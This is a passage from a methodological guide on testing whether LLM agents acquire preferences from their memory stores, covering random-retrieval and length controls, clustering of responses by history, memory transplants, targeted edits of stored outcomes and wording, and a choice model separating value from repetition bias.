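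Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *mini-psych-agent*, came closer to the full design. They gave three models psychological tasks and varied the history in the prompt. The conditions included no history, the last six records, the six records most similar to the current situation, and the whole history. Among other things, they measured how well the agent's choices fitted a neural network trained on human choices, on a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is the human average. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.62 with no history, 0.89 with the last six records, 0.87 with the six most similar records and 0.94 with the whole history.

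This resembles the agent that follows either source. But the six most similar records can include some of the six most recent, and ties went to the newer record, so the two conditions may have overlapped a lot. Cao and colleagues also emptied the memory between runs, so their result concerns only history within a run.

### Controls for relevance, length and a changing store

If retrieved memory raises the rate, the two-by-two design doesn't show which feature of the entries caused the increase. Four further controls can narrow this down.

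| Control | Rival explanation | Result that would support the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Entries drawn at random from the store | Any stored text has this effect, whatever its subject | Random entries raise the rate as much as relevant ones |
| Neutral text of equal length | A longer prompt changes behaviour by itself | Neutral text raises the rate too |
| A frozen store during the test | The agent is copying choices it made earlier in the test | The preference grows when the store is writable but not when it is frozen |
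| Several agents with the same model and different histories | The model had the tendency all along | The agents favour Alder whatever their histories |

Random retrieval matters as a comparison because irrelevant entries can have large effects. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, gave small open models records of a scripted expert doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. They divided the task types into easy and hard, and sometimes supplied records from the wrong group. The table shows success rates for Ministral 3-8B, with its weights unchanged and two records in the prompt.

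| Tasks | No records | Records of easy tasks | Records of hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8% | 47% | 40% |
| Hard | 0% | 11% | 47% |

On the easy tasks, records of the wrong kind produced about four-fifths as much gain as records of the right kind. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that any record can show the model how to format its actions and break a task into steps. On the hard tasks, the wrong records produced only about a quarter as much gain as the right ones. Comparing memory with no memory would have given impressive results in both cases, but on the easy tasks it would have greatly overstated how much the model used relevant experience.

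For the purchasing agent, a random draw is a useful control only if much of the store is unrelated to suppliers. If forty of its forty-three entries contain praise for Alder, a random handful will too. The experimenter can avoid this problem by drawing from episodes about translation or spreadsheets.

Longer prompts can also make an agent worse. In another text-based simulator, ScienceWorld, Ferraz and colleagues found that giving Ministral four records of a hard task instead of one lowered its success on hard tasks from 18% to 13%. The content of the extra records may have confused the model, or it may have handled the longer prompt poorly. Replacing the extra records with neutral text of equal length would separate these explanations. Liu and colleagues used a similar control in *The Memory Curse*, keeping the number of visible rounds fixed and replacing their content. The neutral text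 should match the real entries in format, position and number of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Ordinary entries about unrelated work are better than gibberish, which wouldn't normally be in an agent's memory.

A control can also fail by missing the part of the text that matters. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) corrupted some of the conversation turns behind an agent's text memory. Altering details in 40% of turns lowered recall by 17 percentage points, while random text made no difference on average. The random text changed 40% of the turns that contained an answer and the altered details changed 37%, so missed answers don't explain the difference in recall.

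Freezing the store prevents the agent's choices during the test from affecting its later choices through retrieval. If the program keeps saving entries, the retriever can return the agent's first order from Alder when the agent places its second. A slight lean in the first few trials could then grow into a strong one. But an agent with a frozen store cannot respond to new outcomes, so an experimenter has to test responsiveness separately.

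### Built-in tendencies and different histories

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) illustrates how a built-in tendency could pass for an acquired one. Szeider gave agents a memory store and no task, told them they could do what they wanted, and ran them for ten cycles. Each of six models had three runs.

In all six runs of GPT-5 and o3, the agents took on projects. One o3 agent, for instance, designed an algorithm modelled on ant colonies, wrote code for it and looked for bugs. In all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1, the agent reflected philosophically on its own nature. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in some runs and experimented on their own behaviour in the others. Only Grok 4 showed all three patterns. If patterns had been assigned to runs at random, in the proportions found overall, the chance of three or more of the six models showing a single pattern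 across all their runs would have been only about 3%.

The GPT-5 agents' taste for building things looks much more likely to have come with the model once their runs are compared. Someone who examined only one agent would have found a store full of project notes and might have concluded that the agent had developed the taste itself. However, there were only three runs per model, and Szeider used low temperatures, which reduce randomness in the output and so tend to make runs of the same model alike. Low temperature can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 ran at a temperature of zero and its runs still varied.

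For the purchasing agent, the best version of this control gives agents with the same model opposite histories. Suppose Alder is the punctual supplier in the histories of ten agents, and Birch is the punctual supplier in the histories of another ten. The choices follow the histories if the first group later chooses Alder 80% of the time and the second chooses it 20% of the time, but not if both groups choose it 80% of the time.

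Comparing opposite histories also reveals a problem that comparing with an empty store cannot. Suppose the model chooses Alder 60% of the time without memory, and any history at all makes its choices more consistent. Both groups might then choose Alder 80% of the time, and an experimenter who had run only the first group would wrongly attribute the extra 20 points to Alder's punctuality. Cao and colleagues found this kind of effect when they looked into why memory had made choices fit the human pattern better. For the two models where they could measure it, more predictable choices explained 76 to 95% of the improvement in three of the four memory conditions.

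Because an agent's choices determine what its store records, a built-in lean towards Alder would also skew its history. The experimenter can prevent this by dictating the orders during the early episodes, but then the store contains choices that the agent might never have made. Cao and colleagues tried both approaches on four tasks with two models. When they dictated the choices, the agents would have chosen differently 43 to 53% of the time. The best form of memory differed between the two approaches in four of the eight combinations of task and model, so the test is probably worth running both ways. A memory transplant can also separate the history from the agent that produced it.

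### Three ablations from 2026

The following ablations measure task success, not preference, and none includes every control above. They still help us judge how much this kind of comparison can establish.

In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro play *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game that takes hundreds of decisions to complete. Their program wrote a new prompt for each decision, so no transcript carried over. They froze the memory stores and published a digital fingerprint of the contents so that others could check that nothing had changed. They ran ten games per condition.

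| Condition | Games won | Mean score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, reduced prompt | 3 | 70.4 |
| No memory, full prompt | 4 | 69.6 |
| Hand-written skills | 6 | 85.5 |
| Skills from templates | 6 | 83.3 |
| Hand-written skills and summaries of past games | 6 | 82.1 |

The increase from three wins to six gives p ≈ 0.37 on the test that Cheng and colleagues used, so a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time if the two conditions were equally good. Pooling all the conditions with skills against the two without them gives p ≈ 0.15. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between win rates of 30% and 60% would require roughly forty games per condition.

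The skills also have little bearing on acquired preferences, because people wrote them or the templates behind them. The summaries of past games are closer to experience. Adding them did not change the number of wins, but this is weak evidence that they have no effect, because the confidence interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 21.7 points to a gain of 14.9. There was also no condition with summaries but no skills, so the skills could have made the summaries redundant, as with the agent that follows either source.

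Cheng and colleagues then gave the same stores to two other models. The mean score rose by 85% for Qwen 3.6 27B and fell by 18% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and neither model won a game. With only five games per condition, these figures are rough, but they are a good reason to hold the model fixed when comparing histories.

Ren, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning*, tested whether adding any kind of memory helps. Their system, WorldMind, plans household tasks, and in this experiment it ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. The score, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, was 45.0 with no added memory, 36.0 when the prompt included raw records of earlier successes, and 58.9 with the full system. The full system stores distilled lessons and rules about what actions require, and it compares the agent's predictions with what happened.

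The "memory present" condition can take several forms, and some are worse than having no memory. Ren and colleagues had no condition with neutral text of equal length, so it isn't clear whether the content or the length of the raw records did the harm. Distillation alone also doesn't explain the full system's lead over raw records. When they kept the lessons and rules but removed the comparison step, the score fell to 33.9, lower than with raw records. Testing whether raw trajectories or distilled lessons transfer better to new tasks requires an experiment that changes only the format.

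In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) asked which entries a full memory store should discard. Reddy ran GPT-5 mini on ALFWorld with no memory, with an unlimited store, and with fifty-entry stores that used different discard rules. One rule dropped the oldest entry, and two versions of Reddy's own method, TraceRetain, scored entries on features such as success, age and redundancy. Over two sequences of a hundred tasks each, the agent without memory solved an average of 86 per sequence, and the agents with memory solved 96 to 97.5. Reddy then tested most of these agents on fifty new tasks without letting them save anything. The agent without memory solved 39, and the others solved 47 to 49.

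Memory clearly helped, although the evidence on the new tasks is a little weaker than Reddy reports. Reddy gives p < 0.001 for every comparison with the agent without memory. But that agent failed only eleven tasks, so for the agent that solved 47, an exact sign test could not give a p-value below about 0.008. The results are too imprecise to rank the discarding rules, because the confidence intervals for 47 and 49 successes out of 50 run from 84 to 98% and from 90 to 100%.

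Reddy's "Random" condition deleted entries at random when the store was full, but it was not a random-retrieval control, because the retriever still chose the most similar of the remaining entries. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit depended on relevance. It also doesn't show how much the result would vary between histories, because all fifty new tasks for each rule drew on one store from one sequence of episodes. Fifty tasks are enough to show that a particular store was useful, but they provide much less evidence about what the same rule would produce if the agent started again.

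### Why a whole history counts once

In an experiment on memory, the independent unit is a whole history. It starts with an empty store and includes the agent's episodes, the entries the memory writer saves and every response in the final test. Suppose Birch happens to be late with one agent's first order, and the memory writer saves a warning about it. That warning may affect all hundred of the agent's test responses, so together they count as one independent observation.

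The amount of information lost depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ. This is the share of the total variation in responses that comes from differences between histories:

ρ = variance between histories / (variance between histories + variance within histories)

If ρ is 0, it makes no difference which history a response came from. If ρ is 1, all responses from the same history are the same. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard correction, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965. With m responses per history,

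design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = total responses / design effect

With ten histories, a hundred responses per history and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the 1,000 responses carry as much information as about 33 independent ones. If the agents choose Alder about half the time, the margin of error is roughly 17 percentage points, or closer to 20 after allowing for the small number of histories. Treating the responses as independent would give a margin of 3 points.

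Collecting more responses from the same agents hardly helps, as the table shows for the same ρ.

| Histories | Responses from each | Total responses | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 27 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 33 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 108 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |

Responses from one history can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent responses (3.3 in this case). The variance formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) implies the same limit for any group of correlated judgments. A new history usually costs more than another response because it requires a full run of episodes, but beyond about ten responses per history, the money is better spent on new histories.

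Values of ρ near 0.3 occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected twenty answers to each of 120 prompts from language models and measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. The 2,400 answers therefore held about as much information as 407 independent answers. The value of ρ for an agent's histories will depend on the model, the memory store and the test, so it should come from a pilot. It will be close to 1 if the agent answers the same question repeatedly at temperature zero, because the answers will be nearly identical.

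The simplest analysis calculates one choice rate per history and compares those rates. Another option is to use clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for benchmark questions that come in related groups. According to *GYROval* (2026), this method usually needs at least about fifty groups, and with 11 to 20, a test designed to have a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of 8 to 12%.

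With only a few histories, a permutation test is safer. The experimenter lists every way of dividing the agents into two groups and counts how often the gap between the groups is at least as large as the observed one. Small studies limit how low the p-value can go. Three agents with pro-Alder histories and three with pro-Birch histories can be divided in only twenty ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10, even if the two groups behave in completely opposite ways. With four agents on each side, the smallest is 0.03.

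Some comparisons are more precise than the design effect suggests. The experimenter can use the same frozen store in several conditions and subtract each agent's rate with random entries from its rate with relevant ones, which cancels any accident of history that affects both rates equally. Pairing doesn't help in comparisons with the condition that has neither source, because agents with the same model are effectively the same agent when they have no text from their histories.

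One random seed, the number that starts a computer's random sequence, may control the simulated deliveries and another the model's sampling. A new history needs new seeds from the first episode onwards. Rerunning the final test with a new seed only adds responses to an existing history. It is better to match the environment seeds across conditions, as Cao and colleagues did, so that each condition faces the same random events. Three histories, the number in *Can an LLM dream?*, may be enough to establish a large effect but not a moderate one. The 17-point drop in recall varied by only 5 points between histories, but with half as many altered turns the drop was 7 points and varied by 7.

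Agents that exchange messages or share a store do not have independent histories, so the whole group counts as one run. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this problem for identical copies of an agent. Even separate histories differ from a sample of people, because responses from one model share the same parameters and training, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out. A hundred histories with GPT-5 mini can show how that model responds to experience, but testing whether other models respond the same way requires running those models too.

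### Fixing the criteria in advance and checking an LLM judge

The full set of five conditions allows ten pairwise comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real differences between conditions, at least one would still pass the 5% threshold by chance about 40% of the time. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends naming one or a few main comparisons before collecting data and correcting for their number with Holm's method. With three comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05, and testing stops at the first failure.

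For the purchasing agent, the main comparison might be between relevant and random entries, with recent context absent in both conditions. The plan should also state how many histories to run, which runs to exclude and how small a difference would count as no effect. Cheng and colleagues handled exclusions well by taking the first ten completed games in each condition by start time, which kept them from choosing among the extra games after seeing the results.

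Choosing the number of histories is harder. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) suggests either a power analysis or adding runs until the averages stabilize. Adding runs is reasonable if the experimenter stops once the confidence interval is narrow enough. Stopping as soon as the difference becomes significant produces too many false positives.

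Researchers can also report unplanned comparisons, as long as they identify them as unplanned. *Externalise the Memory* (2026), a preregistered study of an embodied agent, compared the same model weights with and without retrieval. Retrieval nearly tripled the success rate. This was the most decisive comparison in the study, but the researchers had not registered it as a primary test, and they marked it as exploratory.

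An order from Alder needs no interpretation, but other signs of preference do. For example, the experimenter may use another LLM to judge whether an agent's emails to suppliers have become warmer towards Alder. If the judge makes different mistakes in different conditions, it can produce a measured difference where there is no real one. Suppose half the emails are really favourable in both conditions and the judge recognises 90% of them. It also wrongly counts 10% of the other emails as favourable when the agent has no memory, and 25% when it has one, perhaps because those emails mention Alder more often. The measured rates would be 50% and 57.5%. People should therefore label a sample from every condition without knowing which condition it came from, and the experimenter should compare the judge's errors between conditions instead of relying on its overall accuracy.

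Repeated ratings from the same LLM judge are a poor substitute for human labels. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. A judge from another model family is more informative, partly because LLM judges can be biased towards their own output. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes this bias, and also that the length and position of an answer can bias LLM judges.

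Judges from different model families may not agree, however. Szeider had all six models rate the eighteen task-free histories for signs of conscious experience on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-5's ratings averaged 1.6 and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 6.9, and the correlation between raters was only 0.23. Consciousness is unusually hard to rate, and judges should agree more about the tone of an email. If they don't, the experimenter should go back to counting orders.

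## Exchanging and editing memories to find the cause

Suppose the purchasing agent orders from Alder 80% of the time with its memory store and 50% of the time without it. The store affects the choice, but removing it removes everything in it at once: the repeated mentions of Alder's name, the record of which deliveries came on time, the enthusiastic tone, and perhaps a lesson that amounts to a command. To find out which of these produces the preference, the experimenter has to keep a store in place and change its contents, either by exchanging it for another agent's or by editing particular entries.

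### How a memory transplant works

A memory transplant has four steps:

1. Let two agents build up different histories, then save the complete state of each: persona prompt, memory store, model settings and any conversation still in the prompt.
2. Make copies that mix the parts under comparison. Comparing persona with memory takes four copies: each persona with its own memory, and each persona with the other's.
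3. Freeze the stores and give every copy the same tests, away from the original agents so that the tests don't enter their memories.
4. See where the mixed copies fall between the two unmixed ones.

An agent that gets its own store back should behave as before, and it is worth running that case to catch software faults.

If two agents differ only in their memory stores, giving one the other's store makes them identical, so the result is known in advance. The transplant is informative when another difference, such as persona or model, pushes the recipient away from the donor's preferences.

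### Persona against memory

Alisch and colleagues compared the effects of memory and persona. They put fifty agents, each with a fixed persona and a memory it wrote itself, on three simulated social platforms and gave them no goal. They ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 simulated hours in total, using one open model, Qwen3.5-122B. At scheduled checkpoints, they copied each agent and tested the copy on a battery of tasks that yields 105 measures of personality and behaviour.

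The transplants used a separate world with a fifty-first agent that had a strongly authoritarian persona. Twenty ordinary agents each received the authoritarian agent's memory and kept their own personas. In the reverse exchange, the authoritarian agent kept its persona and received the memory of each ordinary agent in turn. The table gives the average distance from the centre of the ordinary population across all 105 measures, scaled so that the authoritarian agent's most distant checkpoint is 1.

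| | Ordinary memory | Authoritarian memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona | 0.187 | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian persona | 0.567 | 0.898 |

Alisch and colleagues describe both transplants as moving the recipient about 60% of the way to its donor. Measured from the ordinary agents' average of 0.187, the shift is 59% of the gap for the authoritarian memory and 53% for the authoritarian persona. Memory had the larger effect in fifteen of the twenty pairs (p = 0.02), but the difference is small.

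All twenty pairs involve the same authoritarian agent, so the experiment has many recipients but only one authoritarian history, which counts as a single observation. That agent was also extreme, about 14 standard deviations outside the ordinary population. The memory of an agent that mildly favours one supplier might have much less influence over a recipient with a contrary persona. Alisch and colleagues think persona may dominate memory for some donors and memory may dominate persona for others. They ran the transplants in one world with one model, so they can't say how common either case is.

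A more basic problem is that the authoritarian agent chose what to record in its memory and put it in its own words, so the memory probably carried some of its persona to the recipients. Alisch and colleagues acknowledge this link, yet they conclude that experience alone is enough to shift an agent's measured behaviour, which the design doesn't quite support. A cleaner test would exchange memories between two agents with the same persona and different histories. The ten repeated worlds contain suitable material, because each persona went through ten different histories.

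The results from running worlds are more dramatic but weaker as evidence about memory. Alisch and colleagues exchanged the states of the authoritarian agent, which had already fallen silent, and an ordinary agent, then restarted the world with both personas unchanged. The ordinary agent fell silent from its next turn and took no action on any platform in 24 hours, compared with 49 actions in an unaltered continuation. In another exchange, between two active agents named Leonard and Jacquelynn, Jacquelynn received Leonard's state and sent 1,148 messages to particular agents, compared with 53 in an unaltered continuation. Of the 1,148 messages, 37% went to Leonard's regular contacts.

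These recipients received the donor's conversation history as well as its memory store. A model that reads a long transcript of an agent doing nothing, or writing to Leonard's friends, is likely to continue the pattern. Imitation of context therefore predicts the immediate change at least as well as a transferred disposition does. The battery results avoid this problem because those recipients received only the memory store, but they could still have been imitating its text.

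### When the persona prompt disappears

In a different arrangement, a fault in a working agent removed the persona prompt but left the conversation in place. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated a personal assistant named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that began to refer to Paul as if he were someone else. The program sent the persona when it opened a session but not when it resumed one. On resumed turns, the model could still read the conversation in which it had been Paul, but its system prompt (its standing instructions) had shrunk from 44,654 characters to 27,478.

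Fraile Navarro deliberately reproduced the fault. Each session included between one and fifteen automated status checks, followed by a message from a person. In 37 of 40 sessions without the persona prompt, the agent made at least one of three errors: it answered with the code meant for the status check, failed to recognise that the user was writing to it, or treated Paul as a third party. It made none of these errors in the 20 sessions with the prompt on every turn. Restoring the prompt brought Paul back in all ten sessions tested.

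However, losing the prompt wasn't enough to cause the confusion. When a conversation with many details about Paul replaced the status checks, none of 20 sessions showed the confusion. Recent context could evidently sustain the persona for at least one turn.

Some agents also appeared to recover when they hadn't. After the user objected, 13 of the 37 affected agents returned to ordinary conversation. Fraile Navarro then asked agents that had resumed ordinary conversation in this way, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had kept the prompt. The answers were hard to classify because many mentioned both Paul and Claude, and Fraile Navarro revised the categories after the raters disagreed. Under the original categories, the counts were 0 of 18 and 15 of 17, so the revision hardly affects the comparison.

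Differences between the experiments may explain why this seems to conflict with the live transplants, where the conversation and memory outweighed the persona prompt. Alisch and colleagues left a persona in place and measured activity, contacts and style, while Fraile Navarro removed the persona and asked which identity the model claimed. The models and programs also differed. Fraile Navarro tested only one model and one program, and kept the history in the prompt throughout, so the experiment involved no retrieval.

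Experimenters who transplant memories should save the full prompt at every turn. Suppose the purchasing agent's instruction to be "a cautious buyer who values reliability" disappears whenever a session resumes. The agent may stop favouring Alder, and an experimenter who checks only the memory store and the visible conversation will probably blame the retriever.

### Inheriting another model's history

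Researchers can also transplant memory from one model to another. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had one model begin a series of linked tasks and another finish it. In the shopping series, the agent buys six compatible products, one per session, on a shared budget. The other two series involved planning trips and searching a collection of documents. The second model read the first model's history, including its written reasoning, and the researchers compared these runs with ones in which the second model worked from its own history.

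They measured the change in each habit as

shift = (v_XY − v_Y) / (v_X − v_Y).

Here v_X and v_Y are the average values of the habit when models X and Y each use their own history, and v_XY is Y's average after it inherits X's history. A shift of 0 means Y behaves as it does with its own history, and 1 means it matches X. A negative shift means Y moved away from X, and a shift above 1 means it moved past X.

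For example, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 8.18 words per shopping query and the smaller Qwen3.5-4B averaged 3.82. When the small model inherited the large model's history, Choi and colleagues found a shift of 0.94, so its queries grew to about 7.92 words ((7.92 − 3.82)/(8.18 − 3.82) = 0.94). When the large model inherited the small model's history, the shift was 0.85, so its queries shrank to about 4.5 words.

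Choi and colleagues then tried two ways of editing the inherited history. Pruning deleted the first model's reasoning and kept its actions, observations and answers. Summarizing replaced each session with a summary written by Qwen3.5-27B. In the table, success is the share of the remaining tasks completed, averaged across the three series, and the shift is for query length in the shopping series.

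| History in the prompt | 4B model: success | 4B model: shift | 27B model: success | 27B model: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, raw | 12.2% | 0 | 43.3% | 0 |
| The other model's, raw | 28.6% | 0.94 | 23.7% | 0.85 |
| The other model's, pruned | 12.5% | 0.44 | 25.3% | 0.70 |
| The other model's, summarized | 14.7% | −0.17 | 29.9% | 0.46 |

The small model benefited from the large model's raw history, but lost nearly all of that benefit when the researchers deleted the reasoning. The large model did worse with the small model's history in any form, though a summary did the least harm. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash replaced the 27B model, raw history was again best for the weaker model and a summary was best for the stronger one. For the Qwen pair, both kinds of editing made the second model resemble the first less across the habits that Choi and colleagues could compare, in every series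 and in both directions.

A stronger model's history also contains more successes, so the recipient may have had an advantage because the right products were already bought. To check this, Choi and colleagues kept only the cases in which the two histories had the same pattern of success and failure across all earlier sessions. The small model's gain in the shopping series fell from 34.6 percentage points to 23.5, and the large model's loss fell from 33.4 to 14.5. Earlier results therefore explain only part of the effect.

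The matching is good for successes, because a shopping session succeeds only if the agent buys one particular product. It is looser for failures, because two agents that fail can buy different wrong products and have different amounts left to spend. Only 45 of the 150 shopping series qualified, and these may not be typical. The matched comparison also covers only success rates, so it doesn't show whether the habits shifted by the same amount.

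The shift formula has a weakness when both recipients change in the same way. In the search series, the small model had a shift of 4.04 in searches per session after reading a summary of the large model's history, which looks like a huge overshoot. But the large model had a shift of −3.93 after reading a summary of the small model's history. Given the baselines, these shifts mean that the two models averaged roughly eight and ten searches, though neither had averaged more than about four with its own history. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the summaries, not to anything the models took from each other. An experimenter should therefore run the exchange in both directions. It would also help to give each model a summary of its own history, because the baselines in the table come from raw histories.

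In all these experiments, the program put the history directly into the prompt, without a memory store or retriever. The results are evidence of how far a model will adopt habits from text in its prompt, and a shift of 0.94 is very large. Since reading the donor's transcripts can produce a large shift, one that appears after transplanting a memory store may have the same cause.

The effect of stored text also depends on the model that reads it. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same persona and the same three short memories of resisting pressure to break rules, then tested them in 96 workplace scenarios, most of which included such pressure. The persona and memories raised Gemma 4's rate of following the rules from 91.2% to 97.1%. The changes for GLM-5.3-Flash (−0.2 points) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (+1.2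 points) were too small to distinguish from zero. Gemma started a little lower than the other two, so it had more room to improve. The study also tested the persona and memories only in combination, so the memories may not have caused the improvement.

Kang and colleagues also asked each model beforehand how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Every model expressed strong commitment to the rules in every run, with or without the added text. These answers alone would not have revealed the differences between the models or the effect on Gemma. An agent's stated liking for a supplier could easily be as uninformative, so experimenters should measure what the agent orders.

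In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) separately varied the model that wrote a memory store and the model that read it. According to Kang and colleagues' account of the results, facts stored in a fixed format transferred reliably, while moving compressed notes changed accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the direction of the move. If a purchasing agent loses its preference after a change of model, the cause may therefore be that the new model reads the stored notes differently.

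### Three edits that separate the explanations

Transplanting an agent's whole history changes facts, outcomes and wording together. An experimenter can change them one at a time by editing the memory store, as long as the edit covers every entry on the subject. If the experimenter edits a record to show late deliveries by Alder but leaves in place a lesson to choose Alder for its punctuality, the two entries contradict each other, and the agent's choice may depend on which one the retriever returns.

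**Changing one stored preference.** Suppose the purchasing agent's stored memories record a preference for Alder for parts and a firm named Cedar for courier work. The experimenter rewrites the entries about parts to record a preference for Birch and leaves the courier entries unchanged. The agent should then order parts from Birch and still send parcels with Cedar. If its choice of courier changes too, the edit has changed something more general, such as the tone or length of the prompt.

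A lasting preference and imitation both predict this result, so the edit needs an extra test with unfamiliar options. In one version of the store, punctual suppliers led to good results and cheap ones to trouble. The other version reverses this. The agent then chooses between two new suppliers, one punctual and one cheap. If it has a lasting preference, its choice should depend on which version it has. An agent that merely repeats the names of past suppliers can't use either version to choose, because neither new name appears in the store.

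The experimenter can permute the recorded outcomes while keeping the actions. Suppose the memory store holds thirty orders, twenty from Alder and ten from Birch, and twenty-one of the thirty arrived on time. The experimenter moves the "on time" and "late" labels between records, which leaves the agent's past choices and the total number of on-time deliveries unchanged.

| Version of the store | Alder on time | Birch on time | Lasting preference predicts | Imitation of past actions predicts |
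|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 20 | 3 of 10 | Alder | Alder |
| Outcomes evened out | 14 of 20 | 7 of 10 | Only the built-in tendency | Alder |
| Outcomes reversed | 11 of 20 | 10 of 10 | Birch | Alder |

A random shuffle would break the link between supplier and outcome on average, but a single shuffle might preserve some of it by chance. Choosing the counts avoids that.

The reversed version is the stronger test. When the outcomes are evened out, an agent could reasonably infer that a buyer who chose Alder twenty times had a reason, so a remaining preference for Alder would only weakly suggest imitation. In the reversed version, Birch has never been late, so choosing Alder is much harder to justify. This version also helps detect a subtler kind of copying, in which the model repeats only the orders that went well. Such a model would find eleven good orders from Alder and ten from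 Birch and split its choices about evenly, whereas an agent that compares the suppliers' rates should choose Birch.

These predictions assume that the model receives the whole record or an accurate tally of it. If the retriever returns only five entries, the experimenter should check the log to confirm that those five have the intended balance. Editing the raw trajectories and rerunning the memory writer tests the whole system, including whether the memory writer records outcomes, while editing the finished entries tests only how the model uses them. An agent might fail the first test and pass the second because its memory writer records the agent's actions but not their outcomes.

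One edit keeps the facts in each memory but makes the wording neutral. For example, "Alder came through again, as brilliant as ever!" becomes "Order 14: bearings from Alder, due 3 March, arrived 3 March." If the agent prefers Alder because of its deliveries, the preference should remain after this edit, though the agent's emails to Alder may become less warm. If the preference came from copying enthusiastic language, it should weaken. The opposite edit, which keeps the enthusiasm but makes the deliveries late, is also useful.

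Rewriting memories in a neutral tone may delete real evidence, since "worth paying extra for" is a judgement about value as well as a compliment. It may also add the leanings of the LLM that does the rewriting. The experimenter can use the same LLM to rewrite both a pro-Alder and a pro-Birch history, and have people check that they can answer the same factual questions from the old and new versions. The rewritten entries should also match the originals in length.

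The summaries that Choi and colleagues used are a rough version of this edit. They removed the small model's tendency to copy long queries, but they also shortened the history and probably lost some facts. It would be valuable to try a stricter version on the authoritarian agent's memory, replacing it with a neutral account of the same events. If that account still moved recipients most of the way to the donor, Alisch and colleagues would have a much better case that experience was responsible. If the effect mostly disappeared, the agent's voice and opinions would be the likelier explanation.

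### The same edit with memory in the weights

An agent whose memory is in its prompt could always be copying that text. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed a single preference in RPMem, a system that puts no history in the prompt. RPMem encodes each session as a block of numbers and merges it with the block from earlier sessions. It then converts the result into a small set of adjustments to the model's weights, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The underlying model, Qwen3-8B, stays fixed.

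Zhao and colleagues wrote two user histories that differed in one statement about learning materials. In one, the user needed materials accessible to visually impaired people. In the other, the user disliked video and audio and preferred printed text. Both histories also mentioned that the user drives only manual cars, and both continued with the same ten turns of other conversation. The researchers then asked the model to choose the best resources for learning Python from four options. It chose audiobooks after the first history and printed books after the second. When they asked about a rental car, it chose the manual one both times. Reversing the order of the options changed none of these choices.

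The model had no earlier words in its prompt to copy, so recent context and direct imitation of retrieved text cannot explain the result. But the result comes from only one pair of histories, the preferences belonged to a simulated user who stated them outright, and the model had no outcomes to learn from.

The contrast with prompt memory is also smaller than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues trained the encoder so that the adjusted model, without the text of a session, would give nearly the same next-word probabilities as the unadjusted model gives when it can read that text. If the unadjusted model imitates a history it reads, an encoder that meets this goal will make the adjusted model imitate it too. On the weights-only view, only the adjusted model has learned something, even though the training aims to make it behave like the model with the text in its prompt.

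The outcome and wording edits would be just as useful when the memory is stored in the weights. The experimenter can't change one delivery record in the weights, but can edit the original history, encode it again and have the agent choose again. If the outcomes in the thirty orders were reversed, RPMem encoded the edited history and the agent still chose Alder, moving the memory into the weights would have preserved the old pattern of choices without the reasons for it.

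## Telling a preference from a habit of repeating choices

An agent that orders from Alder ten times in a row may value Alder's punctuality, or it may tend to repeat its last choice. While Alder stays punctual, the orders look the same either way. In a simple model of choice, the two explanations lead to different predictions, most clearly when the payoffs change.

### A choice rule that allows for both

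The model gives each available option a the probability

p(a) ∝ exp(βq(a) + bR(a)).

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so dividing each option's right-hand side by the total across all options gives probabilities that add up to 1. q(a) is the value of option a, which for a supplier might be the share of its deliveries that arrive on time. The decision precision, β, sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 values have no influence, and at a very high β the agent almost always takes the highest-valued option. R(a) is 1 if a was the agent's previous action and 0 otherwise, and b is the repetition bias. A positive b favours repeating the last action and a negative b favours switching.

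With two options, values affect the choice only through their difference multiplied by the precision, βΔq. Suppose a "valuing agent" has no repetition bias and expects 90% of Alder's deliveries and 30% of Birch's to arrive on time. If β is 2.5, βΔq = 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5. A "repeating agent" values the suppliers equally but has a repetition bias of b = 1.5. After an order from Alder, both agents choose Alder again with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or 82%.

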